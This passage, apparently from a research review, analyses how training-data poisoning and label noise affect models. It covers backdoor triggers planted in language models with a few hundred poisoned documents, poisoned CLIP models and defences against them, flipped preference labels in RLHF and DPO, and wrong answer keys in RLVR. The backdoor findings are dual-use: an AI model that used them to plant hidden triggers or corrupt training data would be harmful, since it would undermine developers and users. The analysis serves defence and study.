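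Souly and colleagues found the largest model no easier to poison than the smallest, while Bowen and colleagues found larger models more susceptible, but their experiments varied different things. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data, so only size changed. The 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues saw about 22 times as much clean text as their smallest. If clean text dilutes the poison at all, larger models must be somewhat more susceptible for the number of poisoned documents needed to stay constant, as Souly and colleagues themselves argue. However, their results suggest that the dilution is weak, because halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes also changed little. Larger models would therefore need to be only slightly more susceptible to offset it.

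The tested doses probably explain more. At every model size, poisoning failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, so the number needed could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without the difference being detected. At 250 documents, the effect was also so far above the threshold for success that a modest advantage for one size would be hard to see. Bowen and colleagues measured how much of a behaviour each model had learned, so they could detect smaller differences.

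The three studies are therefore compatible. For a simple triggered behaviour, the number of poisoned documents needed changes little with model size, while for some other behaviours larger models learn more from the same dose of poison. Larger models have an advantage under random label errors, but none of the studies supports inferring that they are also safer from poisoning because the poison is a smaller part of their data.

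It is less clear how long a planted behaviour lasts. Souly and colleagues didn't test their pretrained models after chatbot training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish behaviour survived chatbot training even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens.

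### Image-text models

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from images and captions collected from the web. Training places each image close to its own caption, and far from other captions, in a shared feature space. CLIP can then classify a photograph without further training by finding the nearest of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a duck". Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, call it the first technique with significant "effective robustness" on ImageNet-V2, a later test set for ImageNet. This means that CLIP scored higher on ImageNet-V2 than the accuracy line of Miller and colleagues would predict from its score on the original ImageNet test set.

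Carlini and Terzis trained models of the same kind on 3 million captioned images. Three poisoned examples were enough to make 40% of the models assign a chosen photograph to a chosen wrong class. Placing a backdoor took more poisoned examples, and with 300, or 0.01% of the data, it worked about half the time. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not drop significantly.

Here too, larger networks learned the backdoor more reliably. A network with 1 million parameters never learned it, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. With 300 poisoned examples, the effect stayed about the same whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. A number of poisoned examples that is barely enough for a small dataset may therefore be too few for a larger one, so the language-model result may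 not hold for datasets of every size.

CLIP's vulnerability to poisoning and its gains under distribution shift both come from its web data. Unfiltered captions cover far more kinds of image than a curated dataset, and anyone who can publish a web page can add to them. That doesn't mean a model's accuracy under shift makes it easy to poison. The poisoned models were much weaker than the record-setting CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. In a later reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the poisoned models classified only about 17% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Carlini and Terzis also didn't test whether the models that do best under shift are the easiest to poison, which would have required comparing a range of models.

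Carlini and Terzis compare their 0.01% poisoning rate with the roughly 1% that earlier backdoors in ordinary classifiers needed, but the earlier attacks used correctly labelled images and theirs used false captions. When Huang and colleagues kept the captions correct, a backdoor at a 0.07% poisoning rate worked 95% of the time with one type of image network, but only 19% of the time with another. The rate for the first network is still far below 1%, but the difference is much smaller than a factor of 100.

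### What later work on CLIP changed

Defences improved quickly. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP, which sometimes matches images with similar captions from a random pool instead of their own. It cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and of a backdoor attack from 78% to 0%.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) found in *Better Safe than Sorry* that RoCLIP also lowered accuracy on ten other datasets, by an average of 9.7 points without further training and 8.3 points with a linear classifier on top. Some of that loss may come from shorter training, since they trained RoCLIP for half as many passes as the other methods because longer training made it easier to poison. Their own method, SafeCLIP, first trains on images and captions separately, so that a picture of a cat ends up near other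 pictures of cats before its false caption can pull it away. It then matches images with captions only for pairs that already fit well, and gradually admits more pairs. SafeCLIP cut the success rate of almost every attack they tried to between 0% and 2%, with 5% the highest, and kept average accuracy about level with ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues found that the shared trigger that makes the attack work also makes the poisoned images easy to spot. It pulls them into a small region of their own, far from everything else. When 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image in a random batch of 1,024 usually has no other poisoned images near it, so it stands out as an outlier. With a ResNet-50, their preferred detector gave a poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack. After they removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and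 retrained, most attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, and accuracy barely changed. The detector did worse with a vision transformer, falling to 71% on the attack with correct captions.

The same search turned up a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. The original 3-million-image collection contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered a matching trigger pattern from their own model and from a publicly released one trained on a larger collection. When they added these patterns to ordinary photographs, the models gave the cake answer 92% and 99% of the time. Errors can therefore do this kind of damage without an attacker if they are consistent.

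Someone who has only the finished model can't filter its training data, but they can fine-tune it on clean pairs. *CleanCLIP* (2023) did this to poisoned models and removed several backdoors with little loss of accuracy. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) found that the method fails on some triggers with a regular structure, such as stripes or overlaid text. Adding stripes to the altered images used in CleanCLIP's fine-tuning made it work against stripes but not against overlaid text, so a user who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of choosing the right alterations.

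### Splitting the data and voting

All of these defences could fail against a new attack. Voting can give a guarantee that holds for any attack that uses up to a fixed number of poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi developed this approach for deep networks in 2020. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the most common prediction. The part an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so adding a poisoned example affects one part and changes at most one vote.

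Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. The prediction therefore can't change after an attacker adds r examples if

2r < n₁ − n₂.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, 150 for "waterbird" and 100 for "landbird". The margin is 50, so adding 24 examples cannot change the result, whatever they contain, but adding 25 might produce a tie. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes, because it can affect both the part that loses the old example and the part that gains the new one.

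This lowers accuracy, since each model sees only a small part of the data. With 50 larger parts, the models might be better and vote 45 to 5, a margin that protects against 19 added examples. In this case, using five times as many models raises that number to 24 but makes each model considerably worse.

The loss of accuracy can be especially large under distribution shift. If the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds were split into 250 parts, each model would train on about 19. The 56 images of waterbirds on land could reach at most 56 parts, so at least 194 models would train without one. If those models all rely on the background and call a waterbird on land a "landbird", they win by at least 194 votes to 56. The guarantee only ensures that the prediction stays the same, so it would protect this wrong answer against up to 68 poisoned examples. A procedure can therefore gain a proven tolerance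 of poison but lose accuracy on rare groups, which a shift benchmark measures.

Defending large language models by voting looks difficult. Protecting even a yes-or-no answer against 250 poisoned documents requires a margin of more than 500 votes, so at least 501 models must be trained separately, each on about a five-hundredth of the text.

### When every label is correct

Checking labels by hand can't solve the problem either, because correctly labelled examples can also poison a model. Suppose an animal's class depends on a single measurement, with the true boundary at 0, and the closest training examples on either side are at −1 and 1. A support vector machine puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0. If someone adds a correctly labelled example at 0.1, the boundary moves to −0.45, and the model misclassifies everything between −0.45 and 0.

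In this example, more clean data limits the damage because it leaves a smaller gap for the attacker to exploit. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, prove that this isn't true of every problem. Some are learnable from clean data but not when an attacker who knows the test input can add any number of correctly labelled examples. Learning a linear classifier with several features is one such problem if examples can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. However much clean data there is, the attacker can still cause errors on a substantial share of test inputs.

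The result is less bleak if the attacker can add only t examples. Blum and colleagues show that a suitable learning method can then succeed with an amount of clean data roughly proportional to t, so in theory more clean data can protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. This doesn't seem to hold for ordinary language model training, since Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times as much clean fine-tuning data made little difference.

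## Wrong feedback in the training of language models

Language models get much of their final training from feedback on answers they have written. Sometimes a person or another model judges which of two answers is better, and sometimes a program compares the final answer with an answer key. Both kinds of feedback can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them, because judges misread or disagree and answer keys contain mistakes.

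### Learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer a score, and the main model then learns to write answers that score highly. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, describe the usual assumption that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

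σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The difference between the scores, known as the reward margin, is therefore the model's estimate of the log-odds that people prefer the first answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. It trains the main model on the pairs themselves, using the margin

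m = β[ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

and the loss ln(1 + e^−m), where y₁ is the answer recorded as better. Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before DPO began, and β is a constant such as 0.1.

A wrong preference label swaps the winner and the loser. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, A still wins 66% of the recorded comparisons. The ranking stays the same, but the log-odds of A winning fall from 2.2 to 0.66.

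| True preference for A | Log-odds, clean labels | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 |

Flipped preference labels weaken clear preferences the most. When 30% of labels are flipped, no pair can have log-odds above ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so an answer that almost everyone prefers looks only slightly better than one that 90% prefer.

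In DPO this directly limits how much the model changes. With β = 0.1 and a true preference of 90%, ideal training on clean labels would multiply the model's odds of writing A instead of B by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. With 30% flips, the factor is about 760. (Both are large because small changes in the probability of each word multiply over a whole answer.)

### What ranking accuracy hides

Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four base models. They conclude that accuracy on held-out pairs is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. Accuracy held up about as well on RewardBench, a set of chat, reasoning and safety comparisons that can differ a good deal from the training data.

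The figures for 30% flips are less reassuring than that conclusion. They give the share of each model's best accuracy that remained.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

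Guessing gets half of all pairs right, so the share of accuracy a model keeps can make it look more robust than it is. If a model scored 70% with clean labels, keeping 88.6% of that accuracy would leave it at 62%, cutting its lead over guessing from 20 points to 12. Keeping 78.9% would leave it at 55%. Greater size didn't make models more tolerant of noise here either, since the 7-billion-parameter base model did worst on all four datasets among the models without chat training. The chat version did much better on HH-RLHF, but its earlier training had used part of that dataset.

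As the noise rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, and models trained on different datasets became hard to tell apart. Some of the lost confidence had been unjustified. For UltraFeedback, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 with clean labels to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the margins directly by training two reward models on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, with up to half of the labels flipped. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters. For Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion, it took 32.6%. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

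Gemma's later halving point may be due to its size or its architecture, since the two networks differ in both. If a reward model matched the log-odds of its labels exactly, random flips would reduce every margin to at most 1 − 2η of its clean value, and the average would halve by η = 25% at the latest. Gemma's average halved later than that, so its margins can't have matched the log-odds throughout, and its halving point reflects both the amount of noise and how well the model fitted the data.

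If flips shrank every score by the same factor, margins would be smaller but the highest-scoring answer would stay the same. With finite data, however, random errors in the scores are larger relative to the weakened signal, and some rankings change. At 10% flips, Wu's corrupted models disagreed with the clean ones on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which implies that about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, mostly cancelling out. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

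Researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons, so many test labels are doubtful too. Cannings and colleagues showed that random errors in test labels shrink the measured gaps between models, so the true loss at 10% flips may be larger than 0.9 points.

The flips also made the reward models rely more on answer length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.29 with 30%. Length can be a spurious feature, because longer answers are often more complete but padding doesn't improve an answer. This agrees with Qiao and Low's finding that label noise makes ordinary training depend more on such features. A reward model could therefore keep its accuracy on familiar pairs but do worse where longer answers are no better, although Wu didn't test that.

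To see the effect on answers, he had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as the noise rose and disappeared when half the labels were flipped, which leaves them with no information. The corrupted models gave their picks higher scores as they chose from more answers, but the same would happen with random scores, because the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher. The clean model was also trained on the same data as the others, so the test measures agreement with a clean reward model, which is only a proxy for the quality of the answers.

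### Close pairs

Real annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are similarly good. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. This suggests many preferences are weakly held. It doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because a normal annotation site would record the original choice.

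He then flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, separately, the 30% with the largest. The first nearly destroyed the signal, while the second left most of it intact. For DeBERTa, the first changed 40% of the model's rankings and the second 23%, compared with 20% for random flips.

The loss function suggests that flipped labels on clear pairs should do more damage than flips on close pairs, at least early in training. A wrongly labelled pair with a margin of −3 pulls on the model with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a pair with a margin of zero. It is uncertain why flips on clear pairs did less damage. If the result holds elsewhere, tests with random flips underestimate the harm from annotators who struggle to judge close pairs.

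### Shift and flipped preferences in one study

Unlike the experiments on reward models, *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) compares training methods. It tests several versions of DPO under distribution shift, then tests some of them with flipped training labels. Dr.DPO and rDPO are earlier methods for noisy preferences, and rDPO corrects the loss specifically for random flips. WDPO is a form of DRO designed to handle small changes in the data as a whole.

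Their own method, TPO, has three parts. It gives more weight to groups with a high loss, trains on slightly altered internal representations of the prompts, and penalises large margins. The last part changes the loss for a pair to

ln(1 + e^−m) + ρ max(m, 0).

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss on a pair by increasing the margin m, even when the pair's label is wrong. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) for ρ between 0 and one half, which is 2.2 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.85 at ρ = 0.3. This margin equals the log-odds of the labelled preference when everyone prefers the same response but a share ρ of the labels has been flipped. The penalty therefore keeps training from raising the model's confidence above the level that such labels justify.

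The penalty has no effect while a margin is negative, so a mislabelled pair that the model still ranks correctly pushes it towards the wrong label as strongly as in DPO. TPO limits how far the model can memorise a wrong label, but doesn't prevent it from starting to memorise it.

For the shift experiment, Jian and Yang had small language models complete short openings from emotional texts. An automatic scorer gave higher scores to completions that expressed fear and, with less weight, anger. Four tests then changed the topic mix, replaced some words in the prompts with synonyms, gave anger more weight than fear, or made all three changes. The table gives average accuracy on test pairs from the training source and across the four shifts.

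| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, same source | Qwen2.5-0.5B, shifted | Llama-3.2-1B, same source | Llama-3.2-1B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 82.6 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.8 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 85.2 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

TPO leads in every column. Counting three partial versions of TPO, there were seven methods, and Dr.DPO had the worst average rank with both models, 6.50 and 7.00. (The ranks also include worst-group accuracy.)

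Dr.DPO ranks low under shift because it is less accurate on clean labels in general. On pairs from the same source, it trails DPO by 2.1 points with Qwen and 4.6 with Llama. Under shift, the gap narrows slightly to 0.7 and 3.4 points, so the low rank doesn't show that a method built for noise handles shift badly. The shifts are also mild, since DPO with Llama loses only about one point on average.

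The methods ranked differently in another of the paper's tests. After training on UltraFeedback, Dr.DPO had the highest average over six general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, at 28.95%, compared with 28.77% for TPO, 28.30% for DPO and 28.00% for WDPO. These gaps are tiny, but they are evidence against Dr.DPO being weak outside its training data.

In their noise experiment, Jian and Yang flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels and tested on clean ones, using only the Llama model. All methods lost accuracy as the noise rose. When the flips were random, rDPO did best, while TPO generally beat plain DPO and roughly matched Dr.DPO. When the flips targeted the pairs with the largest margins, Dr.DPO did well at low noise rates and TPO beat every other method at higher ones. Wu's results for reward models suggest that flipping the closest pairs might have been a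 harder test.

The evidence that TPO has both kinds of robustness comes from two different training procedures. The noise experiment used only TPO's penalty on large margins, with its group and prompt parts switched off. With Qwen, that reduced version averaged 83.4% under shift, below both full TPO and WDPO. With Llama, each one-part version scored within a point of full TPO's 88.7% and above DPO, so the reduced version may be a good compromise there. But the noise and shift experiments also used different learning rates and tuned ρ separately, so no single configuration has been shown to perform best in both.

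rDPO, which did best on random flips, has no score in the shift experiment, so its rank there is unknown. Jian and Yang also helped every method in the noise experiment by choosing its settings on clean validation labels, which someone with noisy preferences might not have.

### Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

For maths and programming, developers often replace preferences with an automatic check, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns 1 if the check accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then gives every attempt an advantage,

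A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

The effect of a wrong answer key depends heavily on which wrong answer it contains. If 4 of 16 attempts give the right answer and 6 share the same wrong one, a correct key gives the right attempts an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6. If the key instead contains the common wrong answer, the six attempts that match it have an advantage of 1.3 and the right ones −0.8. If it contains a number that no attempt produces, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If it contains a wrong number that only one attempt produces, that attempt has an advantage of 3.9.

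Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose answer keys were all wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy was lower than after training on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, a standard test, and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box worked at least as well as training on the wrong keys. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

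They also tried five modified algorithms at 50% noise, one of which they gave the true noise rate. None was consistently better than GRPO, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on maths, science and graph puzzles. When up to 30% of the answer keys were wrong, most combinations of model and subject did almost as well as with correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science when 70% were wrong. Llama models in those two subjects, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, did worse from 50% upwards.

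### How the wrong keys were made and checked

Part of the disagreement comes from supposedly wrong keys that were in fact correct. Shao and colleagues had reported that training on entirely wrong keys came within five points of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang started with a dataset from that work, inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking program didn't recognise an equivalent way of writing the answer.

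They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem and a second model to compare formats, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. (If 16.4% was the true share of right answers, finding eight or more among 20 would happen only about 1% of the time, so the original dataset may have contained more. A final manual check of 100 examples found no errors by the comparison model.)

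Rahman and colleagues made their wrong keys by sampling 96 attempts at a problem and taking the most common answer that the automatic checker rejected. They did not otherwise test whether this answer was wrong, and it can easily be a correct answer in a form the checker doesn't accept. However, they used only problems for which the checker had accepted at least one of 16 earlier attempts, which excludes problems where it never accepts the right answer.

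If 16.4% of their supposedly wrong keys were also right, a stated noise rate of 70% would really be about 59%, and 50% would be about 42%. Those rates are still high, so although faulty checking can exaggerate the tolerance to noise, it probably doesn't explain all of it.

The two teams also judge success differently. Rahman and colleagues emphasise whether the model keeps improving on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it falls short of a model trained with correct keys. A model that went from 50% to 75% with correct keys and from 50% to 66% with wrong ones would have kept most of its gain by the first measure and lost nine points by the second. After training on entirely wrong keys, Zhu and Kang's model scored higher than before training when given one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points lower when given several.

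The findings are close at low noise rates, since a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is consistent with either account. They conflict more at rates of 50% and above, where the studies differ in their models, problems and selection as well as in their checks.

Results on naturally occurring errors support the more pessimistic view. Zhu and Kang corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected version than on the original, so such errors evidently harm even large models. The study didn't compare how well different methods handle distribution shift when trained on clean data, so it can't show whether the methods that generalise best lost the least accuracy.

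### A threshold for noisy rewards

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask when noisy rewards merely slow learning down and when they reverse it. Their analysis depends on

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the probability that a correct attempt earns the reward and FPR is the probability that a wrong one does. If both kinds of error occur at rate η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor by which random flips weaken a two-class label.

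In the simplest version, let p be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. Under GRPO it changes over time as

dp/dt = −c (J/s) p²(1 − p)²,

where c is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and if J is negative, p rises towards one. At J = 0 there is no systematic change. In this theory, any checker that is better than chance eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, and noise only determines how long it takes.

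Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. After 1,410 training steps, the results were:

| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
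| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. But accuracy after a fixed number of steps is still lower with more noise. The theory predicts that the accuracy curves will eventually meet, but the runs were too short to show whether they would.

The formula also explains why the two rows with J = 0.3 differ. At the start, when most programs are wrong, withholding rewards from 70% of correct programs makes rewards rare and their standard deviation small, so J/s is 1.6. Rewarding 70% of wrong programs gives a J/s of 0.7. The model should therefore learn more than twice as fast with the first kind of noise, and the gain with that noise was larger, 3.2 points compared with 1.8. The formula is less accurate at J = −0.1, where it predicts only a slow decline but the model collapsed almost completely. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write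 longer programs, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, lowering the real J further.

Their noise is also milder than the noise from a wrong answer key. They draw a new random error for every attempt, so over many attempts at a problem, correct programs still get more reward on average than incorrect ones. With a wrong answer key, the error is the same on every attempt at that problem, so correct attempts never get the reward, and J is −f, where f is the share of wrong attempts that match the key.

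One could average over problems, on the assumption that they all teach the same skill. With a share γ of wrong keys, this gives

J = (1 − γ) − γf,

which reaches zero at γ = 1/(1 + f). If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the limit is 50%. If only 40% of them match the key, it is 71%. Scattered mistakes raise the limit for the same reason that more classes do in image classification. A difference in how widely models scatter their wrong answers could therefore contribute to the limits of 50% and 70% that Rahman and colleagues saw, but nobody has tested this.

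The average predicts poorly at the extremes. For entirely wrong keys it predicts a collapse, but Zhu and Kang's model still improved on single attempts, probably because it learned to put its answers in the right format. When they used random numbers as keys, f was close to zero, so the formula would predict almost no change, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One cause may be the very large advantage that GRPO gives to a rare accidental match.

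### Models that transfer well and tolerate wrong keys

Rahman and colleagues also provide evidence on whether noise tolerance goes with better generalisation under shift. They trained models on eight problems with correct keys and counted the steps to saturation, which they define as the point where the training reward comes within 1% of its maximum. They measured the gain in accuracy on another subject at saturation.

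| Training subject and model | Steps to saturation | Gain on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 10.5 (science) |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 7.0 (science) |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 3.9 (science) |
| Science, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 (maths) |
| Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 (maths) |
| Science, Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | 7.3 (maths) |
| Graph puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 (maths) |
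| Graph puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 9.1 (maths) |

When trained on maths or science, the Qwen models saturated later, gained more on the other subject and tolerated more wrong answer keys than Llama. On maths problems, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong keys as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Llama's written reasoning also supported its correct answers less often than Qwen's did.

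Qwen trained on graph puzzles is an exception. It saturated at 150 steps, not much earlier than Qwen2.5-1.5B did in maths and science, and gained 21 points on maths. Yet its performance fell once 50% of the answer keys were wrong, as Llama's did elsewhere, so strong transfer to another subject didn't guarantee noise tolerance. The rest of the pattern comes largely from comparing two model families, which differ in much besides how fast they saturate. Some of Qwen's gain in maths may also come from learning the answer format, since the Qwen models were base models, while the Llama models had already learned to follow instructions.

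An experiment on a single Llama model gives better evidence about the cause. Rahman and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, fine-tuned it on worked solutions with full reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning on maths problems where 70% of the answer keys were wrong. This version improved the most on both maths tests and on a science test outside the training subject. Without the extra pretraining, fine-tuning on the same solutions brought no meaningful improvement under this noise.

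In this case, one change before reinforcement learning improved both noise tolerance and performance on another subject. This agrees with the image experiments of Jiang and colleagues, in which pretrained weights accounted for the link between clean accuracy and accuracy after noise. Comparing reinforcement learning algorithms on one pretrained model may therefore leave out the main source of tolerance. Zhu and Kang tried five algorithms, all starting from the same Qwen model, and none compensated for the wrong keys.

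## What a leaderboard position says about noisy training data

Most people choose a training method from near the top of a public ranking, rather than comparing methods from scratch, and use it on their own data. If some of their training labels are wrong, how much this helps depends on what the entries in the ranking have in common.

### What the entries share

WILDS gives every entrant the same labelled data, so two entries can differ in their training procedure, including the starting weights, but not in how clean their labels are. Its second version added unlabelled data to eight datasets but left the labelled data and the metrics unchanged, so older scores remain comparable. However, all the scores belong to a single, unknown noise rate, so they don't show what would happen with more wrong labels.

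DomainBed also fixes the datasets, and its code fixes much of the training. By default it runs three trials per method, each with 20 combinations of settings. Qiao and Low mention that one of its datasets, ColoredMNIST, has 25% of its labels flipped at random in the default version. A DomainBed average that includes ColoredMNIST is partly a noise test, but the average alone doesn't show which methods did well on that part.

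Rankings of language models control for much less. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) ranks 14 models on how well they predict and control the running time and memory use of Python programs. The models come from several developers and differ in size, training data and training method at once, so a high score may come from cleaner data, a better training method or both. Data quality alone can matter a lot, as Zhu and Kang found when they corrected the database queries.

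Chambon and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem from each model. This measures how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the model would differ if it were trained again. The programming problems are also public and older than most of the models, so some models' training data may have included the solutions.

### Where two methods would cross

Suppose someone has to choose between Mixup and GroupDRO for a dataset like Waterbirds. In the experiment by Qiao and Low, Mixup led by 3.1 points with clean labels and trailed by 5.0 at 10% noise. If the gap changes in a straight line, Mixup's lead at noise rate η is

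3.1 − 81η,

which reaches zero at η = 0.038. Mixup would be the better choice below 3.8% noise and GroupDRO above it.

Based on the published standard errors, this figure has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 2.2% to 5.5%. With only three trials per method, the true range is probably wider.

The straight line is a bigger assumption. With the same two measurements, the methods would cross at 1.5% if the gap changed with the square root of η, and at 6.2% if it changed with the square of η. There is some evidence that accuracy falls fastest at low noise rates. On Waterbirds+, ERM lost 1.7 points for each percentage point of noise up to 10%, but only 0.9 between 10% and 25%. On CivilComments the figures were 2.2 and 0.8. If the gap between the two methods also changes fastest at low rates, they cross below 3.8%. The line fails at higher rates. At 25% noise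 it predicts a 17-point lead for GroupDRO, but Mixup was slightly ahead and both methods were close to guessing.

The size of the drops suggests that the test labels contained flips too. If they did, the real gap at 10% noise was larger than 5.0 points, and the methods cross at a lower noise rate. With better settings, GroupDRO might have led at every noise rate. The calculation therefore supports little more than the claim that the methods cross at a few percent noise, if they cross at all.

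### Error rates in real datasets

Label error rates of a few percent are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets for wrong labels. They used a trained model to flag labels that looked doubtful, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels the workers checked were wrong.

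For three of the ten datasets, the search covered the entire dataset, not just a test set. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) lists error rates for several training sets that have both noisy and clean labels. Its CIFAR error rates come from new labels that three people gave each image.

| Dataset | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (photographs of objects) | 1.5% |
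| Amazon Reviews (text) | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three people | 9.0% |
| QuickDraw (quick sketches) | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one of the three at random | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes | 26.4% |
| Clothing1M (pictures from shopping sites) | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the three labels | 40.2% |

Caltech-256 is probably below the crossing point, and Amazon Reviews is almost exactly on it. The rest are above it, but that doesn't settle the choice for a dataset like Clothing1M, because the experiment provides no useful evidence about noise near 40%. The experiment also used random label flips, and real labelling errors aren't random.

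Even a single dataset's error rate can be above or below 3.8%, depending on what counts as an error. In the ImageNet validation set, Northcutt and colleagues found a clear alternative label for 2.9% of the images. Adding images that show two of the classes, images that show neither suggested class and images on which the workers disagreed brings the figure to 5.8%. Experts then examined a sample of images that the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would put the total near 20%. More than half of these extra cases had two correct labels. A random flip replaces a right label with a wrong one, so 2.9% is the closest match to the noise in the experiment, though it leaves out the clear errors among the unflagged images.

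### Errors in the test labels

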